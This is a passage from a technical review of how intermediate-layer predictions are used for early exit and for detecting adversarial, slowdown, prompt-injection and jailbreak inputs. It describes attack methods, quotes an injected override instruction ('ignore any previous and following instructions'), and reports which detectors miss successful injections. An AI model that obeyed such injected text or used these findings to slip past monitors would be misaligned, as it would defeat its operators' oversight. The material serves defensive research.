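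The proof also compares the error rate among early exits with p, the last classifier's error rate on all texts. Texts on which the layers agree early are probably easier than average, so the last classifier would get fewer than 10% of them wrong. To improve accuracy, patience must have a lower error rate on these texts than the last classifier would.

In a simulation with equally accurate classifiers, Zhou and colleagues found that a patience of about 3 worked best, whereas ALBERT did best with 6 or 7. They attribute the difference to real classifiers becoming more accurate with depth. Correlated errors could also explain it, since wrong labels would then come in longer runs, and a higher patience would be needed to avoid exiting during one.

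### TextFooler against patience

Zhou and colleagues used TextFooler to attack three versions of ALBERT-base: the complete network, one with confidence-based exit and one with patience-based exit. Each cell below shows percentage accuracy before and after the attack, then the number of queries TextFooler made to the model. MNLI has two test sets, one from the same kinds of text as the training data and one from different kinds.

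| Dataset | Complete network | Confidence-based exit | Patience-based exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 89.6 → 5.5 (58) | 89.4 → 9.2 (64) | 89.9 → 19.3 (75) |
| MNLI, same kinds | 84.1 → 9.8 (80) | 82.2 → 15.4 (82) | 85.0 → 30.2 (88) |
| MNLI, different kinds | 83.2 → 7.9 (86) | 80.5 → 13.8 (86) | 84.8 → 25.6 (93) |
| Yelp | 97.2 → 7.3 (841) | 97.2 → 11.4 (870) | 97.4 → 18.1 (897) |

After the attack, accuracy with patience was about 2.5 to 3.5 times as high as in the complete network, and accuracy on clean text did not fall. TextFooler still succeeded on 64% to 81% of the texts that the patience model had classified correctly. Patience increased the number of queries by 29% on SNLI and by only 7% to 10% on the other test sets, although Zhou and colleagues describe the increase as large.

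Zhou and colleagues explain the gain by the number of classifiers an attacker has to fool. With confidence-based exit, an attacker only has to fool the one classifier that decides the answer. With patience, the attacker has to fool several at the same time, and these may rely on different features. Patience also gives better results than confidence, which fits this explanation. But they don't report the layers' predictions on attacked texts, which would show whether several classifiers kept the original class.

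Part of the gain may instead come from disrupting TextFooler's search. With early exit, two similar queries can stop at different layers, so the output scores that guide the search come from different classifiers and are harder to compare. An attacker who could read the scores of every layer would not have this problem.

The depth at which an attack takes effect should also matter. With perfect layer classifiers and a patience of 6, the network gives the original answer only if the first seven layers all hold the original class. An attack that changes the class at layer 6 would therefore succeed, but one that changes it at layer 9 would come too late. A lower patience would protect against changes at earlier layers, but the network would then have to rely on its weakest classifiers.

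A second set of results seems to contradict the ranking of the two exit rules. Coalson, Ritter and colleagues (2023), in *BERT Lost Patience Won't Be Robust to Adversarial Slowdown*, ran TextFooler against ALBERT with patience and against DeeBERT, which exits on confidence. On QNLI, accuracy fell from 91% to 33% for ALBERT, but only from 88% to 78% for DeeBERT. DeeBERT also kept more of its accuracy on the other four tasks they tested on both models. The models also differ in their underlying network and training, so these results don't show that confidence is the safer rule. DeeBERT's losses are also surprisingly small for TextFooler, which did far more damage to an ordinary BERT.

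### Inputs that keep the network running

Coalson and colleagues mainly studied a different kind of attack, which slows an early-exit model. They changed words so that the early classifiers became unsure and the model ran through more layers before answering. They measured this with efficacy, which is close to 1 if most inputs exit at an early layer and 0 if none exit early. The table shows averages calculated from their results for each model. PastFuture, the third model, decides when to exit using the classifiers it has already passed and estimates of what later ones will predict.

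| Model | Clean text | Ordinary TextFooler | Slowdown attack built on TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeeBERT (5 tasks) | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| ALBERT with patience (7 tasks) | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| PastFuture (5 tasks) | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.14 |

The slowdown attack removed about 60% to 75% of the savings from early exit. In *Dynamic Transformers Provide a False Sense of Efficiency*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) independently developed an attack that removed an average of 80% of the savings across several early-exit models.

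According to the survey *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025), the attack by Chen, Chen and colleagues pushes neighbouring classifiers towards different predictions to reset the patience counter to zero. This raises the switch count S, but perhaps not by much. With a patience of 6, a single switch in the middle of the network is enough to prevent an early exit, as in the trajectory 00000011111, whereas a patience of 2 requires at least five switches across the eleven layer classifiers. The switch count should therefore be more useful for detecting slowdown attacks when patience is short.

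Coalson and colleagues also tried two defences. Models trained on attacked texts hardly ever exited early, even on clean text. Asking ChatGPT to correct the texts first worked better. On 50 attacked MNLI texts, the average exit moved from layer 11.5 to layer 7.5, and accuracy rose from 54% to 66%. But running a large language model on every input would take far more computation than early exit saves.

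A slowdown does limited harm in a single classifier, because a 12-layer network can't run more than 12 layers. An operator with enough capacity to run every input to full depth loses only the savings from early exit. The risk is greater when many users share that capacity. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes GateDrain, an attack on systems that answer easy inputs on a device and send uncertain ones to a larger model in the cloud. The attack raised the share of inputs sent to the cloud from 46.3% to 99.9%. In a simulated service near its capacity, response times for the slowest 1% of ordinary requests rose about tenfold.

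*Two-dimensional early exit optimisation of LLM inference* (2026) attaches a small classifier to every layer of a large language model and lets the model stop partway through the text as well as partway through the layers. If the model answers after the first few sentences, an attacker gains nothing by changing the later ones, but changes to the first few may have more influence.

### Late exit as an alarm

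Recording the exit layer takes no extra computation, so an operator might treat an unusually late exit as a sign of manipulation. The next table shows what would happen to several trajectories with a patience of 6 when the complete network's final label is 1.

| Labels at layers 1 to 11 | Mismatches | Switches | Exit layer | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11111111111 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| 00001111111 | 4 | 1 | 11 | 1 |
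| 01010101111 | 4 | 7 | 12 | 1 |
| 00000011111 | 6 | 1 | 12 | 1 |
| 00000000000 | 11 | 0 | 7 | 0 |

The trajectories with no mismatches and with eleven mismatches exit at the same layer. Exit depth therefore can't reveal an attack that takes effect only at the last layer, even though such an attack would produce the most mismatches. Early exit has already given the original answer by then, so missing the attack matters less, unless the operator wants to know about it. A late exit means that the layers changed their prediction partway through, which also happens on difficult clean texts.

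The results of Coalson and colleagues suggest that texts altered by TextFooler exit somewhat later than clean ones. If efficacy is roughly the average share of layers skipped, TextFooler moved the average exit of the patience model from about layer 8.2 to layer 9.4, and the slowdown attack moved it to about layer 11. These averages don't show how many clean texts exit just as late, so they can't give a detection rate.

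The shift also depends on the model and the task. On QQP, TextFooler's texts exited slightly earlier than clean ones in DeeBERT. Coalson and colleagues suggest that ordinary attacks often make a classifier confident in the wrong answer, which encourages an early exit. But Gu and colleagues cite a study by Varma and colleagues in which TextFooler, PWWS and a third ordinary attack slowed an early-exit BERT as a side effect. Varma and colleagues attributed slowdown to confidence rising and falling from layer to layer. Late exit may therefore be a weak sign of ordinary attacks, but it should be a stronger sign of attacks designed to cause delay.

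An operator willing to give up the saved computation could run every text through the complete network and compare the early-exit label with the final label. This comparison would catch the trajectory of eleven zeros, which exit depth misses. With a patience of 6, the two labels can differ only if at least seven layer classifiers in a row disagree with the final label, so this is a strict version of the mismatch rule. It would raise fewer false alarms than flagging three or more mismatches, but would also miss more attacks.

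*SABER* (2026) checks whether a model's answer stays the same under small disturbances, rather than whether its layers agree. The method is for models that write out their reasoning before answering. It disturbs the reasoning at intermediate steps, scores how stable it remains, and stops once the score passes a threshold. This saves reasoning steps rather than layers, and a stable answer can still be wrong.

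*Weaponizing the Exit* (2026) shows how an attacker could learn private information about the inputs to an image classifier by manipulating where the classifier exits. An operator who records exit depth to flag manipulated inputs should therefore be careful about who can see it.

### Replacing the final label

Early exit never computes the later layers' prediction. A defender can also run the complete network and then use the earlier layers to correct its answer. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *FACM*, built such a system for convolutional image networks. It has four steps:

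1. A linear classifier on each intermediate layer predicts the class, as in the detectors described earlier.
2. For each of these classifiers, a second small classifier combines its prediction with the complete network's and produces a corrected one.
3. Other modules use the layer predictions to reconstruct the image, then run the reconstruction through the original network.
4. A small decision network gives each of these corrections a weight. FACM picks one or three of them at random, favouring those with higher weights, and averages their outputs.

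Yang and colleagues train the layer classifiers on clean images, but the decision network also needs attacked images for training. They offer a proof that attacks affect intermediate layers less than the last one. The proof relies on the fact that fewer images match a longer sequence of layer labels than match its first part. This means an attacked image can keep the correct label at earlier layers, but it doesn't show that it will, so the evidence for FACM is experimental.

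The next table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10. The PGD attack repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the network's error, and the Square attack only queries the model. The last row averages accuracy over five attacks, including DeepFool and Square but not PGD.

| Images | Original network | FACM, attacker knows only the network | FACM, attacker knows the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.4% | 92.1% | 91.9% |
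| PGD | 0% | 11.3% | 0.6% |
| DeepFool | 4.0% | 77.6% | 13.4% |
| Square | 0% | 70.3% | 70.3% |
| Average of five attacks | 3.0% | 62.7% | 41.2% |

FACM recovers many correct labels when the attacker doesn't know about it, but an attacker who does can defeat it almost completely with PGD, even when each pixel may change by only 2 steps out of 255.

Random selection may account for much of the improvement. Yang and colleagues also tested a defence that randomly resizes and pads the image and uses no intermediate layers. Against attackers who knew only the network, its accuracy averaged 67.2% on the same five attacks, slightly better than FACM's, and was 93.5% on clean images. FACM did better against PGD, although Yang and colleagues report both 11.3% and 25.6% for what appears to be the same test. Combining the two defences raised the average to 75.1%, so the intermediate layers seem to help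 beyond the effect of randomness.

A faster version of FACM leaves out the image reconstruction. Yang and colleagues added this version to a network they had already trained to resist attacks. On CIFAR-10, average accuracy against the five attacks rose from 35.6% to 54.4%, but accuracy against PGD stayed at about 52%. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 4.7 on CIFAR-100.

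The full FACM system takes about two to three times as long as the original network to classify an image, and it reduces accuracy on clean inputs by 0.9 to 2.5 points when attackers know the whole system. This loss affects all clean inputs because FACM may change any input's label. If 1% of inputs were attacks and the CIFAR-10 averages applied, overall accuracy would fall from 93.5% to 91.4%. Attacks would have to make up about 6% of inputs before FACM improved overall accuracy, though it could be worth using at a lower rate if mistakes on attacked inputs were much more harmful than ordinary ones.

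A defender could limit the loss of clean accuracy by correcting only flagged inputs, but this works only if the detector raises few false alarms. Sun and colleagues applied their middle-layer vote only to flagged images, and it still lowered clean accuracy more than FACM does.

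## Intermediate predictions in generative language models

A generative language model predicts the next token, so its output layer turns a vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Researchers can apply that output layer to the vectors of earlier layers and get a prediction trajectory without training a task-specific classifier. If the prompt is a true-or-false question, an operator could compare the probabilities of "True" and "False" at each layer to get a list of labels like BERT's, then compute mismatch and switch counts. But most researchers who use these trajectories compute other scores, and some of the strongest detectors of injected instructions don't compare layers at all.

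### The logit lens and the tuned lens

In a GPT-type model, as in BERT, each layer adds its result to the vector it received. After the last layer, the model normalizes the vector and multiplies it by an output table W, which holds one set of weights per token. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies these two steps to hₗ, the vector after an earlier layer l:

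LogitLens(hₗ) = norm(hₗ) W

The result is what the model would predict if the later layers added nothing. The method needs no training, but it works poorly in some models, as Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, two openly available models, the method's top prediction at more than half the layers was often the token the model had just read. A mismatch count based on such predictions would be high for every input.

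The logit lens can also favour some tokens regardless of the text. Belrose and colleagues averaged its predictions over many texts and compared them with the average of the model's final predictions. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia 160M and the 75 times larger Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits.

One cause is that different layers encode the same information differently. Another is that the later layers add something other than zero on average, which the logit lens leaves out. The tuned lens corrects for both with a learned matrix Aₗ and a learned list of constants bₗ for each layer:

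TunedLens(hₗ) = LogitLens(Aₗhₗ + bₗ)

Belrose and colleagues freeze the model and train these translations on ordinary text to bring each layer's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. Training runs for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, which takes less than an hour on a machine with eight GPUs.

The next table compares the two lenses with a linear layer classifier, for a model whose vectors have 4,096 numbers.

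| | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Layer classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned parameters per layer | None | 16.8 million | 8,194 for two classes |
| Training data | None | Unlabelled text | Labelled examples of one task |
| Training target | None | The model's final probabilities | The correct class or the final label |
| Possible predictions | Any token | Any token | The classes of the task |

The tuned lens most resembles a layer classifier trained on the final label, because it learns to reproduce the model's output, including its mistakes. Belrose and colleagues chose this target because a probe trained on correct answers can learn things that the model hasn't learned. They also checked that the lens relies on the same features as the model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, they erased one direction at a time from the layer's vectors. Directions that affected the lens more also tended to affect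 the model's output more, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

The same training target could also hide disagreement between layers. Training rewards the tuned lens for matching what the later layers will predict, so it may show the final answer at a layer where the model has not yet reached it. The choice of lens also affects the depth at which a prediction appears to settle. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues, 2026) compared the depths at which the top predictions of the logit lens and the tuned lens stopped changing in GPT-2. The two depths were within one layer of each other on only 45% of examples and were essentially uncorrelated. An operator who set a mismatch threshold with one lens therefore couldn't reuse it with the other.

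### Injected prompts as unusual trajectories

With some misleading prompts, a model's earlier layers predict the correct answer more often than its last layer does. Belrose and colleagues repeated an experiment by Halawi and colleagues on more models, using prompts whose worked examples had wrong answers. In BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, accuracy on a sentence-comparison task peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the last one. A mismatch count is meant to detect this pattern.

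They then tested prompt injection, using an anomaly detector instead of a count. They ran Pythia 12B on nine multiple-choice tasks, with and without an added instruction to "ignore any previous and following instructions" and print a particular wrong answer. The trajectory consisted of the log probability of every possible answer at each layer or, for tasks with only two answers, the difference between their log probabilities.

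Two standard anomaly detectors were trained only on clean trajectories. The isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random values and treats a trajectory as unusual if few splits separate it from the rest. The local outlier factor treats a trajectory as unusual if the data around it is much sparser than around its nearest neighbours. The table gives AUROCs, with local outlier factor results for both lenses.

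| Task | Score, clean → injected | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Vector at one middle layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 67.1% → 0.0% | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| MNLI | 54.3% → 0.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| QNLI | 54.3% → 0.0% | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| QQP | 60.7% → 6.5% | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| SST-2 | 82.9% → 49.1% | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| MC TACO | 0.40 → 0.06 (F1) | 0.68 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| ARC-Easy | 72.8% → 31.7% | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
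| ARC-Challenge | 43.5% → 24.7% | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| SciQ | 95.5% → 62.6% | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

Detection with the tuned lens was near-perfect on the first five tasks, which ask the model to classify a text or answer a yes-or-no question. The logit lens did much worse on most of them, partly because of the anomaly detector. With the isolation forest, the logit lens had an AUROC between 0.78 and 0.95 on those five tasks.

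The last column shows a simpler detector, which measures how far a prompt's vector at one middle layer is from those of clean prompts. It matched the tuned lens on the first five tasks and averaged 0.89 over all nine, against the tuned lens's 0.87. Detecting these injections therefore didn't require a sequence of predictions.

The results also do not show that the layers disagreed. If the injected sentence made every layer unusually confident in the planted answer, the trajectory would be anomalous but the mismatch count would be zero. The clean prompts had no added sentence, so the anomaly detectors may also have reacted simply to the extra text. A fairer control would add a harmless sentence of similar length to the clean prompts.

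Belrose and colleagues suggest that detection is nearly perfect when the attack pushes accuracy well below chance, but two tasks don't fit this pattern. Detection was perfect on SST-2 even though accuracy fell only to about chance, and the tuned lens detected the attack poorly on MC TACO even though the model's score fell sharply.

### The 2026 re-test

Pettyjohn and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-2 and two LLaMA-3 models while trying to make trained lenses smaller. A full translation matrix has d² numbers for vectors of length d. They replaced it with the identity matrix plus the product of two thin matrices, which together have 2dr numbers, with r = 64 by default. This cut the number of learned parameters by 98.4% for the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA.

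They used the nine original tasks and added LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning. The first two columns of numbers are the average AUROCs they report with the local outlier factor. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Lens | Five classification tasks | All ten tasks | The other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Logit | 0.995 | 0.844 | 0.69 |
| GPT-2 | Tuned, full matrix | 0.992 | 0.846 | 0.70 |
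| GPT-2 | Tuned, thin matrices | 0.997 | 0.834 | 0.67 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Logit | 0.995 | 0.920 | 0.85 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Tuned, full matrix | 0.997 | 0.898 | 0.80 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Tuned, thin matrices | 0.997 | 0.893 | 0.79 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | Logit | 0.999 | 0.862 | 0.73 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | Tuned, thin matrices | 0.997 | 0.889 | 0.78 |

The near-perfect results on the five classification tasks were replicated in all three models, where every trained lens averaged at least 0.99. But the untrained logit lens did just as well. Pettyjohn and colleagues conclude that its large disadvantage in the first study appears to be specific to Pythia models. That is plausible, but they didn't rerun Pythia, and a change in prompts could explain some of the difference, since the first study's prompts included worked examples and theirs mostly didn't.

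Detection was weak on the knowledge and reasoning questions (ARC, SciQ and LogiQA) with every lens. The trained lens did better than the logit lens on the largest model, scoring 0.80 against 0.68 on ARC-Easy and 0.67 against 0.56 on SciQ. These figures come from only 200 questions per task.

The results may be weak because the answers to knowledge questions change from one question to the next, so clean trajectories vary too much for an injected one to stand out. In a classification task, the same few answers recur, so clean trajectories resemble one another. Failed attacks are probably not the reason, since in the median task the attack got LLaMA-3-8B to give the planted answer on 93% of questions, and the 70B model on 100%.

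Neither study compared these detectors with one that used only the final probabilities. An instruction to print a particular answer presumably makes those probabilities unusual too, so it is unclear whether the intermediate predictions provided any information about these attacks that the output didn't.

### Uncertainty along the prompt

The study of jailbreak prompts mentioned earlier, *What Intermediate Layers Know*, also uses the logit lens, but follows the tokens of the prompt instead of the layers. At one chosen layer, it computes the entropy of the predicted next token after each token of the prompt:

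H = −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

Entropy is low when one token has most of the probability and high when the probability is spread over many tokens. The main score is the share of steps at which entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts. For these prompts, entropy typically falls in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B but rises in Gemma-7b, so an operator would have to determine the direction for each model.

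At about 69% of the network's depth, this score had an average AUROC of 0.94 in Llama and Qwen and 0.76 in Gemma across six pairings of harmful and harmless prompt sets. Average entropy was a less consistent signal. On one pairing, its AUROC was 0.89 in Qwen but only 0.67 in Llama and 0.62 in Gemma.

The signal was weaker at the last layer than in the middle ones, as noted earlier, but by how much depended on the model. Measured by the rank correlation between entropy and position in the prompt, the AUROC changed as follows:

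| Model | About 69% of depth | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Gemma-7b | 0.80 | 0.46 |

The drop is large in Gemma and negligible in Qwen. The comparison also slightly favours the middle layer, because the 69% position was the best on average in the same tests.

The score failed on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. When such prompts from the JailbreakBench set replaced the ordinary harmless ones, the average AUROC fell to 0.35 in Llama and Qwen and 0.44 in Gemma. These values are below chance, so the score tended to rate the harmless prompts as more suspicious than the harmful ones. It seems to depend on how a prompt is written rather than on whether the request is harmful. The study didn't compare the score with simple features such as the prompt's length or topic, or check whether the harmful prompts got a harmful answer.

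These results are a reason to look at middle layers, but they provide little evidence about layer disagreement, because each score comes from a single layer. A prompt's entropy could fall steadily at layer 22 whether or not layers 21 and 23 predicted the same tokens.

### Internal consistency and wrong reasoning

Xie and colleagues use a score much closer to the mismatch count. They read each layer's answer to a true-or-false question with the logit lens and define internal consistency as the share of earlier layers that agree with the final answer. In terms of the mismatch count D, this is 1 − D / (n − 1). If 24 of the first 31 layers in a 32-layer model agree with the last, internal consistency is 24/31, or about 0.77.

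The researchers tested internal consistency on models that write out their reasoning before answering. In one puzzle, Mistral-7B had to decide whether Polly, a "jompus", is "amenable", using a list of rules about made-up creatures. One chain of reasoning followed the rules to the correct answer and had an internal consistency of 0.875. Another relied on a rule that wasn't in the list, reached the wrong answer and had a consistency of 0.656. These were the highest and lowest values among the chains sampled for the puzzle, so most differences would be smaller. But averaged over four models and four datasets, wrong answers had lower consistency than correct ones.

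Low consistency doesn't always go with low accuracy. Asking a model to write out its reasoning made its answers more accurate but made its layers agree less. Xie and colleagues suggest this happens because the middle layers attend most to the question and the reasoning, while the later layers have the most direct influence on the answer and may not use everything the middle layers computed. Larger models also tended to be more consistent, so a consistency threshold would have to be specific to both the model and the prompt style.

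When Xie and colleagues used internal consistency to weight the votes of sampled chains, as described earlier, they reported gains of 1.8 to 4.9 percentage points. These are gains over a single answer without sampling, and much of the improvement comes from taking a vote at all. Averages over the four datasets, for ordinary step-by-step prompts, were as follows:

| Model | Single answer | Unweighted vote | Using final-layer confidence | Weighted by internal consistency |
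|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 60.6% | 61.8% | 62.2% | 62.4% |
| Llama-2-13B | 67.9% | 68.9% | 69.9% | 70.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 71.2% | 74.6% | 74.9% | 76.1% |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 76.8% | 79.6% | 80.1% | 80.6% |

Consistency weighting scored 0.6 to 1.7 points higher than an unweighted vote, but only 0.2 to 1.2 points higher than a method that uses the last layer's confidence. With prompts that broke each question into simpler ones, the last-layer method did slightly better than consistency weighting in three of the four models. The earlier layers therefore contain only a little information about errors that isn't also in the last layer.

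Xie and colleagues tested internal consistency on ordinary questions, not manipulated ones. It estimates how likely an answer is to be correct. It could be very high when a model follows an injected instruction from its early layers onward, and low when an ordinary question is difficult. Belrose and colleagues found that questions whose answers settled in later layers of Pythia 12B tended to be those the model took longer to learn in training. The correlation was positive on all 11 tasks, ranging from 0.16 to 0.66.

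### Probes that recognize injected instructions

A defender can also train a classifier to recognize the content of an attack directly. *PIShield* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this for prompt injection. It is based on the idea that an email or web page given to a model as data shouldn't contain instructions, and that a model trained to follow instructions will represent them differently from other text.

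The detector was trained on 20,000 examples made from Wikipedia passages and the data portions of ordinary tasks, half of them with an inserted instruction. Each text was passed through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and a separate logistic regression for each layer was trained to tell the two halves apart from the last token's vector. The finished detector uses only the layer that did best on held-out examples. Its classes are "clean" and "contaminated", and it raises an alarm when the classifier on that layer detects an instruction, whatever the other layers predict.

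PIShield wrongly flagged an average of 0.5% of clean texts across six datasets and missed 1.4% of injections across eight. If 1% of inputs were attacks and these rates held, about two thirds of the inputs it flagged would be attacks, compared with about 2% for the mismatch rule on BERT. The two methods were tested against different attacks on different models, so the comparison shows only how far apart the published results are. Zou and colleagues report that PIShield stayed effective against attackers with full access to the model and the classifier.

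Its main weakness is that a detector trained to spot instructions may flag the many legitimate emails that contain requests. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) cite the AgentDyn benchmark, in which defences that had looked effective on fixed tests blocked helpful instructions in changing environments. They also cite a study in which the length, position or visual appearance of the injected text could explain a hidden-state probe's near-perfect score.

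The place where a probe reads harmful content best may not be where that content influences the output, so a probe's accuracy is weak evidence about where an attack takes effect. Pettyjohn and colleagues looked for toxic words in the lens predictions of different components of LLaMA-3-8B, then altered each type of component to make the model's output less toxic. The feed-forward outputs contained the weakest signs of toxicity, but altering them reduced toxicity the most, by 34%. Across component types, the rank correlation between the strength of these signs and the reduction in toxicity was −0.43.

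### Injections that succeed and injections that fail

An injected instruction can be present in a prompt without changing what the model does. Gupta and Tembey tested five internal signals separately on attacks that had succeeded and attacks that had failed:

- PIShield looks for signs of an injected instruction in the last token's vector.
- The Jacobian lens translates a layer's vector into words the model might go on to use, and a probe then looks for concepts related to attacks.
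- An exposure probe, from a study by Dong and colleagues, checks just before the model answers whether it has read an injection.
- The role-confusion score measures how closely the model's representation of untrusted text resembles that of a privileged system message.
- Attention Tracker measures how far certain attention heads turn away from the user's instruction.

They ran 2,000 attacks on each of two models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, and used a language model to judge whether each response followed the injected instruction. Qwen's responses did in 800 cases and Gemma's in 569. The table gives the AUROC of each signal against the same 1,000 harmless prompts.

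| Signal | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| Jacobian lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role confusion | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |

In both models, PIShield and the Jacobian lens detected failed attacks better than successful ones, while the other three signals detected successful attacks better. Gupta and Tembey suggest that the model can easily recognize and therefore reject an obvious injection, while a subtler one leaves less trace of recognition but influences the answer more. A probe that recognizes injected instructions may therefore do worst on successful attacks, which matter most.

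Successful and failed attacks also differ in wording, length and type, so other explanations remain possible. Gupta and Tembey strengthened some failed attacks by adding a sentence that presented the injected instruction as authoritative, and kept the versions that worked. These make up 41% of the successful attacks on Gemma, so a signal could do well there partly by reacting to the added sentence. They make up only 7% of those on Qwen, where the pattern is just as clear. The comparison also puts PIShield at a disadvantage, because its designers gave it only the untrusted text, while here it received the whole prompt, including the user's own instruction.

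BASIS, another study that Gupta and Tembey cite, gives more direct support. A probe trained to detect injections did so perfectly in six models, but its AUROC for predicting which injections would succeed was only 0.707. A probe trained to predict success averaged 0.953.

None of the five signals measures disagreement between layers. A mismatch count would probably behave more like Attention Tracker than like PIShield, because an injection can make layers disagree only if it changes at least one layer's prediction. An injection that the model detected but did not follow might produce no mismatches.

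The published evidence for content probes is broader than the evidence for trajectory detectors. Zou and colleagues used eight attack strategies on each of four datasets, plus separate long-text and real-world attack sets. The two trajectory studies used essentially one injected sentence. Trajectory detectors have a practical advantage because they are trained only on clean prompts, so in principle they could detect a kind of attack that nobody has labelled yet. Testing that would require a variety of attacks and clean prompts that contain harmless instructions.
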